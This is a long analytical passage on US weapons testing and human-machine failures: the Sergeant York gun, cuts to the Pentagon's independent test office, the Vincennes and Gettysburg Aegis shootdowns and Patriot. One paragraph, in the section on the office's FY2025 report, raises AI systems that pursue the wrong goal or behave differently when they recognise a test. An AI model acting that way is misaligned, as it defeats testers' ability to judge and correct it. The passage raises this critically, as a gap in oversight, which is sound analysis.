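The Army wanted the gun in service within six and a half years of the programme's start in February 1977. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a post-mortem by the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the Army planned to meet that deadline. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics competed for 29 months under fixed-price contracts, using components already proven in other weapons. Army officials visited each company for two days every quarter and otherwise left it alone. The companies had to meet 12 firm requirements but could trade away any of 43 others to cut costs, and Ford gave up night vision. The Army planned one short test before picking a winner and put off much of the remaining testing, including tests of durability in battlefield conditions, until production had begun.

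The Sergeant York prototypes arrived in such poor condition that the Army cancelled a 30-day demonstration. GAO had already recommended in January 1980 that the Army develop both designs further before choosing one. The Army chose Ford's design in 1981. In 1982, after three attempts to show that Ford's prototype was ready for production, the Army's test agencies declared it unsuitable for testing and stopped the trial. The Army ordered 50 guns that fiscal year anyway. GAO (1983) then recommended that the project manager send the Army's under secretary an assessment of the gun's reliability before the next order was due. GAO recorded that recommendation as implemented, and the Army ordered another 96 guns.

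The contract made the program hard to stop. Ford had offered fixed prices for three annual orders, and the Army had to accept each one by a set date, whether or not the gun had passed any tests. A delay would have lost the Army a good price, and the Pentagon told GAO that the technical risks did not justify delaying. The contract also included an unusually broad warranty, which required Ford to correct design faults at its own expense. But the warranty covered only the written specification, as measured in a controlled developmental test, so Ford would owe the Army nothing if the gun met its specification but still could not protect a tank column.

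The Army also limited information about the programme to a few officials, partly to protect the companies' secrets during the competition. GAO thought this had contributed to "unwarranted optimism". In May 1978 the project manager had warned of a related risk, that too little information might reach the people who approved the money. His warning proved correct when the shortage of data became one reason the first year's purchase was cut from the 1981 budget, which delayed the production decision by 18 months.

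GAO did not object to speed itself. The Army bought its Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar plan and had it in service in just over six years. But a hurried programme is more likely to succeed when the weapon has to do little automatically, and the rocket launcher had no radar, did not have to find its own targets and did not shoot at anything that moved. The Army had also scheduled an operational test before full production.

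### What the tests found

In 1984 the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering blocked the third order, for 117 guns, until the Army had run realistic tests. The first tests that summer were too small and artificial to be conclusive. According to Defense Media Network, Representative Denny Smith accused the Army of faking some results, including those from tests in which target drones carried radar reflectors. A small drone returns a much weaker echo than a real helicopter, so the use of reflectors does not prove fraud, but they can make a target too easy to find.

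The definitive tests ended in mid-1985. The first set checked the gun against its contract specifications, and it met or exceeded 141 of the 163 tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 shortfalls particularly significant. The power and actuation system ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260. No audible signal warned the driver, whose head might be sticking out of the hatch, that the turret was about to turn. Two of the shortfalls involved correctly identifying certain incoming objects, and the details were classified.

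The second set of tests put the gun into mock battles. In 51 valid half-hour trials, the Army compared the losses of a force protected by the Sergeant York with those of a force protected by the Vulcan. The gun would pass if it reduced losses by 27 to 36 percent. The Army's experimentation centre thought the trials too few and too varied, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 separate opportunities the gun had to engage an aircraft, and judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency reanalysed the trials without those in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat. It concluded that the gun had passed but acknowledged that the criteria had limitations. The Army secretary's office then found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the limitations.

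The Pentagon told GAO that this was one continuous evaluation and that the later stages had more and better data. That may explain part of the change. But the verdict became more favourable at each step up the Army's hierarchy, and the version that reached the defence secretary no longer included the doubts.

He also had a second opinion from the new operational test office, which reviewed the same data and found that the gun was only marginally better than existing weapons. In the tests, helicopters had stayed beyond the gun's range and inflicted heavy losses on the troops it was protecting. The gun was fit for use at most 64 percent of the time, while the requirement was 90 percent. The Army's own test agency put the figure at 33 percent once it counted delays in supply and administration. Time reported that Jack Krings, the office's director, said the gun as tested was "not operationally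 effective".

Most people who have heard of the Sergeant York know it from stories that are harder to verify. In the best known, the gun locked on to the exhaust fan of a field latrine instead of its target. The Los Angeles Times attributed this to congressional investigators in 1985. Its statement that the gun had "presumably" blown the fan to bits was a guess. The story is technically plausible, since the sensors were designed to detect spinning blades, but the public heard it second-hand. In another story, the gun swung towards a stand full of generals and members of Congress, and several of them hurt themselves scrambling to get out. We Are The Mighty's *M247 tank attacked more toilets than jets* is a popular retelling of that one. GAO's account of the tests mentions neither incident. The documented case against the gun rests on its breakdowns and on helicopters it could not reach, and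 does not depend on either story.

Weinberger cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985. By then the Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns by GAO's count, or 65 by Time's. The last round of tests had cost $54 million, about 3 percent of that spending. Weinberger said the improvement was "not worth the additional cost" and that cancellation would save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). When the government settled with Ford, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) concluded that Weinberger had apparently done the company a favour. The cancellation also left the Army without a modern defence against helicopters, as Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* points out.

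The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York more than five and a half years after GAO first called for caution, but only about two months after the first realistic test ended. The torpedo disputes had followed much the same pattern, with long arguments over opinions and then a quick decision once there was a trial.

### The office Congress created

Congress voted for an independent test office in September 1983, before the Sergeant York's worst results. The Senate approved the idea by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). Supporters could already cite the gun's early troubles and the M16 rifle, which jammed when soldiers and marines used it in Vietnam. The main problem was that each service tested the weapons it wanted to buy, just as the Navy's torpedo station had tested its own torpedoes.

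The office has less power than its reputation suggests. It must approve the master test plan for every programme on its oversight list, and it checks that the services carried out the planned tests. The manufacturer may not take part in the operational tests. The office then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the Pentagon can often build no more than about 10 percent of the planned total until this report arrives. For the Sergeant York, that limit would have been 61 guns instead of the 146 the Army had ordered by 1983. In 1986, after a dispute over the Army's Bradley troop carrier, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot real ammunition at a vehicle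 loaded as it would be in combat.

The office has no veto over a weapon, though news reports sometimes say it has to sign off on one. POGO says the F-35 fighter went ahead despite reports of serious deficiencies, and officials told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the office has no means of enforcement. Its influence comes from publicity. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called it "the hammer", because the services know that Congress and the press will read about any shortcuts they take.

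### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He also ended all contractor support within a week. His main reasons were that an internal review had found the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and that its extra functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, out of a budget of roughly $377 million.

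Robert Behler, who had directed the office during President Trump's first term, doubted that it could still do what the law required. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* quoted him as saying, "It's an enormous job, especially the annual report." Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". He suspected that the Pentagon wanted to protect Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, from embarrassing results. The Pentagon denied any connection with Golden Dome, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

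Hegseth's argument had some support from people who knew the office well. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) that the office's scope had grown and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He called its work valuable but burdensome. Zacharias himself acknowledged that the office did many jobs that no law assigned to it, such as seeking out new test technology. The charge that the office duplicated the services' own test agencies is weaker, because the Army already had such an agency in 1985 and it passed the Sergeant York.

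The claim about speed is harder to judge. Waiting for more tests did delay the Sergeant York, as did budget cuts and production problems. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments have found that operational testing does not cause undue delay, though its sources are mostly critics of the Pentagon. Hegseth acknowledged in November 2025 that buying weapons faster adds risk: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are also in danger when a good weapon arrives late. That is true, but taking more acquisition risk protects troops only if someone can tell which weapons work.

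### What GAO found a year later

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the most detailed account of what the order did. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
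| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO also gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The table may leave out parts of the office that the reorganisation abolished. One of these was the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place for work on AI.

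The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the 92 removals did no harm, because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme, finished testing it or merged it with another. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. POGO counted only the programmes marked for operational testing and found a drop from 251 to 152. The XM7, the Army's new infantry rifle, lost its operational testing oversight and stayed on the list for live-fire testing only. The office had reported that the rifle and its sight were unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

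The action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise (in electronic warfare, for example), or both. They thought weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. GAO did not report any case where this had already happened, and the officers had a professional interest in a larger office. But someone who has never worked on jamming is likely to miss faults in a jammer.

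The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. More junior officials took over their duties on top of their own work. Dyson's research on military learning suggests that this loss of seniority matters, because officials need enough rank to get an answer when they ask a service to fix an expensive problem.

GAO's findings on rapid fielding matter more for autonomous weapons because the Pentagon wants them quickly. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster route that skips many of the usual steps, and the law does not explicitly place it under the test office's oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), so the money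 had bought little visible coverage. Action officers feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Their worry is reasonable, because the Army's accelerated schedule for the Sergeant York postponed the tests that eventually led to its cancellation.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, held the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When Hegseth's order stopped the contract, the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months, while they were trying to take over programmes from colleagues who had left. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository, whether the law should require oversight of middle-tier programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

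GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. The office gained a technical director and a dedicated area for space and strategic warfare, and space and cyber regained posts much faster than land warfare did. A smaller office could be better than a large one spread thinly if it concentrated on the most dangerous programmes, but the Pentagon has not shown that it chose the cuts with that aim. Congress ordered a report on the effects of the cuts, due within 60 days of passing the 2026 budget, but the office had not delivered it by May.

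### AI in the office's own report

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, has no separate chapter on AI or autonomy. Its introduction lists both among the technologies that testers must keep up with, and its chapter on test resources describes what they lack. For autonomous systems, the office wants simulated ranges where real hardware and software can run in realistic combat conditions. For unmanned systems more generally, it wants places where several machines can operate together safely while instruments record what they do. It also wants staff trained in software integration and data analysis, without whom the Pentagon cannot collect enough data to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. In the same chapter, the office promises to study the gaps in expertise left by recent staff cuts.

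The office also plans to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up early, and to use data from a weapon's whole life instead of a single test. Both plans would help with AI in particular because they suit systems whose software changes after delivery. The office has completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how to test whether AI systems can survive attack.

These are sensible requests for machines that fail by performing badly. They would do less to find a system that performs well while pursuing the wrong goal, or one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The introduction does not discuss either possibility. Simulated ranges might even make evaluation awareness worse, because a simulation can contain clues that a real battlefield does not. (The Pentagon has separate test rules for autonomous weapons, but these do not replace an office with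 the staff to check that the services follow them.)

The results in the same report suggest that independent testing still finds many problems. The office judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective in fiscal 2025, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, though eleven systems are too few to prove a decline. More worrying, the office could not reach a full judgement in 10 of its 28 evaluations because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. If the Pentagon fields more weapons early, it should expect more inconclusive evaluations.

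### Taking the reports offline

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This concern has some merit, because current models can read thousands of pages in minutes and a list of weaknesses in American weapons is useful to an enemy. But the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version that can be distributed without controls, so its staff have always had to leave out the most sensitive details. A foreign intelligence service would also have had copies already. According to POGO (2026), which republished the files, they stayed on the site at least until 17 August for anyone who had the addresses.

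The office has withheld reports before. Tom Christie, its director from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking about one report had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online because publicity made the programmes answer for their faults. His argument is stronger now that the office has fewer people, because its remaining influence depends on Congress and the public knowing what it found.

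Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026, asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They had already complained in October 2025 that the Pentagon would not justify the cuts, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025). The new letter set a deadline of 26 August and asked 26 questions, including what analysis supported the promised savings and how the Pentagon would cover the programmes that were no longer on the list. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published five days after the deadline, mentions no reply.

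## Two Aegis cruisers: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Some faults in the way a crew and a machine work together appear only in combat. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two American jets for cruise missiles in the Red Sea, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both ships used Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence system. The Navy concluded both times that people had made the decisive mistakes, but it also found that the equipment on *Gettysburg* had been failing for weeks.

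### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its SPY-1 radar follows many aircraft at once, and the computer opens a numbered track for each one with its position, course, speed and altitude. IFF equipment queries the aircraft, and the computer attaches any reply to the track. Data links pass the tracks between ships and aircraft so a whole force can use the same tracks.

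In 1988 Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. IFF helped only a little. Mode II is military, but airliners and warplanes both reply in Mode III. A correct reply in Mode IV, which is encrypted, is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an airliner cannot give one.

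People therefore had to decide what each track was. An operator selected, or "hooked", a track to read its details on a small screen at the console, then labelled it. The crew could also load rules that labelled tracks automatically, but one such rule in force on the *Vincennes* covered only aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed. The captain and his senior officers sat before four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed tracks as symbols on a map, with lines for course and speed and room for a short written tag, but could not show altitude.

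Firing a missile took several people. An anti-air warfare coordinator chose the weapon, a missile supervisor requested a radar to guide the missile in its last seconds, and the captain turned a key. The captain could stop the process at any point, but he depended on what others told him about the target.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, which taught the Navy the danger of waiting too long. Commanders then rewrote the rules to make clear that a captain need not be shot at before he fires. The Navy also had a warning about the danger of acting too quickly. On 8 June 1988 USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. When the pilot turned as instructed, he had a near miss with another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. The task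 force first sent its ships airline flight times on 28 June.

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m. on 3 July, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The *Vincennes* and another American ship were in a gunfight with Iranian small boats, during which the cruiser entered Iranian waters. Its radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for flights out of Iran.

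About three minutes after take-off, a petty officer reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Someone tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew broadcast warnings on the two distress frequencies without making clear which aircraft they meant, and the pilot was probably talking to air traffic control on other channels. The crew could not easily join that conversation because the ship's only radio for the civilian band was tuned to the distress frequency, and retuning it could take more than an hour.

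Meanwhile a round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew fights the ship. Another petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards them. At 10:24:05 Rogers turned the key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the Airbus 8 miles away at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

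### Where the tapes and the crew disagreed

Aegis recorded its own data on magnetic tape, which Navy analysts compared with the crew's testimony:

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, according to one operator |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Between 6,000 and 8,000 feet, descending |
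| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, corroborated the tapes. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was an ordinary airliner on the pilgrimage route and said they had reported this, although the officer concerned did not remember hearing it. The Pentagon's first public account nevertheless followed the *Vincennes* crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

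Fogarty found a likely explanation for the false IFF code. The petty officer read it from a separate IFF display that accepted replies only from a chosen distance, known as the range gate. When he selected the airliner just after take-off, the gate was over Bandar Abbas. He had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have sent the code. Nobody could prove where the signal came from, but the main Aegis computer, which matched replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

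The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had either read out the decreasing distance, which others mistook for altitude, or confused the two himself. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist favoured "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit a story they are convinced of. Some sailors were remembering readings from after the missiles struck. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was correct for the wreckage about half a minute after impact. These later readings cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired.

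A change in track numbers may also have confused the crew. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. Within about a minute, the data link had matched it to a track from the *Sides*, and its number became 4131. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the *Vincennes* selected that aircraft for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed that the crew wrongly attributed to Flight 655. Fogarty ruled out a crossover because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. But a sailor who called up the old number would have read accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. The match in speed may be a coincidence, and it is impossible to tell from the tapes.

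### The dispute over the lesson

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, was harder on the officer who sat beside the captain as his main adviser on air threats. A glance at the small screen in front of him would have shown the officer that the aircraft was climbing. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable.

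Time reported that senior Navy officers had feared for weeks that the tragedy would damage Aegis, until leaks showed that the inquiry blamed its operators. Critics answered that the displays had made the errors more likely, and much in the inquiry itself supports them. Commanders had to look away from the large screen to find the altitude. The IFF display could show a reply from an airport next to an aircraft that had already left that airport. Once someone typed "F-14", the tag stayed on the screen even if the evidence no longer supported it. During the firing sequence, the missile supervisor pressed the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the anti-air coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons when his console prompted him to choose a weapon.

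The investigators were also poorly placed to judge the displays. The recordings held no recoverable data from the part of Aegis that ran the large screens, so nobody could reconstruct what Rogers and his two senior officers had done at their consoles. A Navy weapons laboratory and the office that managed Aegis provided the technical analysis. There is no sign that the analysts misread the tapes, which the *Sides* and intelligence sources confirmed. But the inquiry brought in medical specialists to explain the sailors' behaviour and no comparable outsider to examine the design. A June 1992 thesis, which The Black Vault has published with the inquiry, looked for causes in the organisation and its circumstances instead of in stress.

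The Navy's view also had some merit. The correct altitude was available at every relevant console, and the crew of the *Sides*, who were not in a gunfight, recognised a routine flight with less advanced equipment. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because Rogers still faced an aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at him and had not responded to his warnings. If Crowe was right, a better screen would probably not have saved Flight 655. Clearer radio warnings, a way to talk to air traffic control and a less hostile default label might have helped more.

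Despite the official verdict, Navy and Pentagon leaders asked for changes to the machine. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF gate that followed the hooked aircraft. Crowe, who visited a mock-up of the system with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, wanted crucial information separated from the rest. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all flights from Iran as assumed enemies. Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and disciplined nobody. A covering memo in another copy of the inquiry shows that the one administrative censure Crist had reported was to be withdrawn.

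### Experiments on decisions under stress

Fogarty and Crist both asked for research on how stress affects the crews of such ships. The Navy responded with the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the *Vincennes* and the *Stark*. Two Navy laboratories ran it, one in San Diego and one in Orlando. It had to address both kinds of error, since only making captains slower to fire would have left them open to another attack like the one on the *Stark*.

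Researchers seated teams at consoles in a laboratory version of an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre and presented them with simulated aircraft whose intentions were unclear. They varied the workload and the ambiguity, recorded what each person did, and used the results as a baseline for testing remedies. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that, in scenarios set in crowded coastal waters, experienced decision makers were "not well served" by the tools they then had. This supported the critics of the *Vincennes* verdict, because experience alone had not solved the problem.

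The San Diego team built a prototype display that brought together the evidence about an aircraft and let officers compare explanations, for example that it was an attacking fighter or an airliner that had not heard the warnings. It also reminded them of actions that were due. On the *Vincennes*, such a display could have shown the steady climb and the civilian IFF reply next to the "F-14" tag. Over the programme's first seven years, researchers found that training and decision aids each improved team performance. They spent the last two years studying the two together.

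The evidence about stress was less clear. In one experiment on training for combat decisions, the training significantly changed how well teams performed, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. A laboratory may be unable to produce the fear of a real gunfight, but the result is still a reason to be careful about attributing the failure of the *Vincennes* sailors to stress.

What the programme produced is better documented than what the Navy installed. McCarthy and colleagues described a self-paced computer trainer, developed when budget cuts and smaller crews had increased the emphasis on training aboard ship. The new display was still being tested for usability ten years after the shootdown, in Schmorrow's *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (1998). Public evidence is lacking that it became standard equipment on cruisers, so in the NATO handbook's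 terms the poor display was a lesson identified, with a promising remedy that had passed some of its tests.

### The Gettysburg

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. The group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen on 21 December 2024, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at a Super Hornet that was returning to the carrier after refuelling other jets. The pilot saw the missile turn towards the jet, and he and his weapons officer ejected before it hit. Both survived. A second missile, fired about a minute later, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another Super Hornet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

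The Navy published its 152-page investigation almost a year later, in December 2025. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, had been getting worse for weeks and failed for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown. IFF had also broken down repeatedly. At times it showed out-of-date information, failed to display encrypted replies or did not match replies to tracks. The strike group had done very little about it.

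According to The War Zone, the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command, and the people on watch believed that both systems were working. They also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The crew had restricted the ship's radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the group's airborne warning aircraft was also having problems.

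At 11:25 p.m. universal time, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had seen an enemy missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral in command should have stepped in to prevent the second shot.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Its crew had not helped plan that day's attack. In their two-day joint exercise, the crews had moved down a list, and a strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more time for them to discover what did not work and try something else.

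Investigators held the captain, Justin Hodges, mainly responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025), but they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy had already relieved Hodges in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

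### What the Navy ordered, and what it has shown

When Navy officials released the report, they said the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. They said the IFF problem had turned out to affect ships across the fleet, and contractors were changing the software. The Navy's surface warfare training organisation had also started 15 initiatives. The investigating admiral recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their own practices.

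Nearly all the evidence that this happened comes from the officials themselves. The $55 million shows that the Navy took the software seriously, but an official described the work as on a path towards completion, which suggests that some ships still had the fault a year after the shootdown. The Navy has not published results from the 15 initiatives, or a test showing that the new software keeps friendly aircraft correctly labelled in combat. It also blacked out many of the report's conclusions and its disciplinary measures. Investigators found that some of the aircrew's accounts of the shootdown had reached social media because the crew was upset that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

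The Navy's shortest public account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It omits the equipment altogether, including the fact that IFF had been failing and that other ships had the same problem.

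### Blaming the operator

The computer on the *Vincennes* had the right altitude and code, but the officers believed what they told one another instead, whereas the watch on the *Gettysburg* trusted equipment that was failing. Fogarty's remark that Rogers might have held his fire if he had used only Aegis data was fair for the *Vincennes*, but as general advice it would have been dangerous on the *Gettysburg* and for the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Operators need to know when a given piece of information is reliable, and that depends partly on design. A crew can train to question IFF, but would find this much easier if the screen clearly showed when its information was out of date.

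Several problems from 1988 recurred in 2024. Both crews expected an attack and took an ambiguous aircraft to be part of it. On the *Vincennes*, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but this changed nothing. On the *Gettysburg*, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both ships had also missed important training. The *Vincennes* had left a fleet exercise early for an urgent deployment and skipped two other exercises designed for the Gulf. Her crew did practise against 17 attacking aircraft in the Philippines, with ordinary air traffic nearby, but they distinguished friend from enemy mainly by encrypted IFF, which could not have identified an airliner.

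Published accounts of the *Gettysburg* incident do not show the specific faults that Fogarty wanted fixed. No one seems to have confused altitude with distance or left an IFF gate over an airfield. The Navy may have fixed both problems, or the conditions that night may not have exposed them. The clearest improvement is probably that investigators became more willing to criticise equipment and senior commanders. The *Gettysburg*'s captain fared much worse than Rogers had, although nobody died in the 2024 incident.

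A finding of human error is often true and still draws attention away from the design, partly because "functioned as designed" means only that the system met its specification. Aegis met its specification in 1988, which did not require the large screens to show altitude. An investigation that checks only whether the machine met its specification will not find a fault in the specification. The Sergeant York's warranty had the same weakness.

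Remedies aimed at people are also cheaper and easier to order. A fleet commander can relieve a captain or add an exercise within days. Changing Aegis involves a programme office, contractors and a budget, and the new software has to work on dozens of ships. The officers who approve an accident report can usually order personnel changes themselves but have to ask someone else to change the software. Blaming the crew also confines the problem to one ship, whereas admitting a software fault raises doubts about every ship with the same software. In the *Gettysburg*'s case those doubts were justified, and the Navy learned how widespread the IFF fault was only after the cruiser had shot down a Navy jet.

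## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in opposite ways in two wars against Iraq. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In March and April 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Engineers had a fix for the 1991 fault ready five days after they learned of it, but the fix reached Dhahran too late. The weaknesses that led to the 2003 shootdowns were older, and by 2017 the Army had corrected only some of them.

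### How Patriot finds and fires at a target

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation of the Dhahran attack, describes the system as it was in 1991. A battery had one radar, a control van and eight launchers, and a battalion command post usually coordinated six batteries. The Army had designed Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The Army expected batteries to move often and to run for only a few hours at each site.

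The radar first searches its whole beam. When an echo looks like a target, the computer calculates where the object should appear next and processes only that area, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms the target and lets the computer track it. Ignoring everything outside the gate saves time, but if the gate is badly placed, the computer can miss a missile that the radar has already detected.

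The computer also classifies each track by how the object flies and whether it answers an IFF query. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Two soldiers in the van see the class as a symbol on their screens and can call up details such as speed if they have time.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in the first mode but permits it in the second. This difference is larger than it looks on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, reproduced in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), where the two modes correspond roughly to levels five and six.

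John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the manufacturer's engineers telling him that the company had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and the early guidance for units was not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed in 1991 because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step of an interception.

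### The clock error

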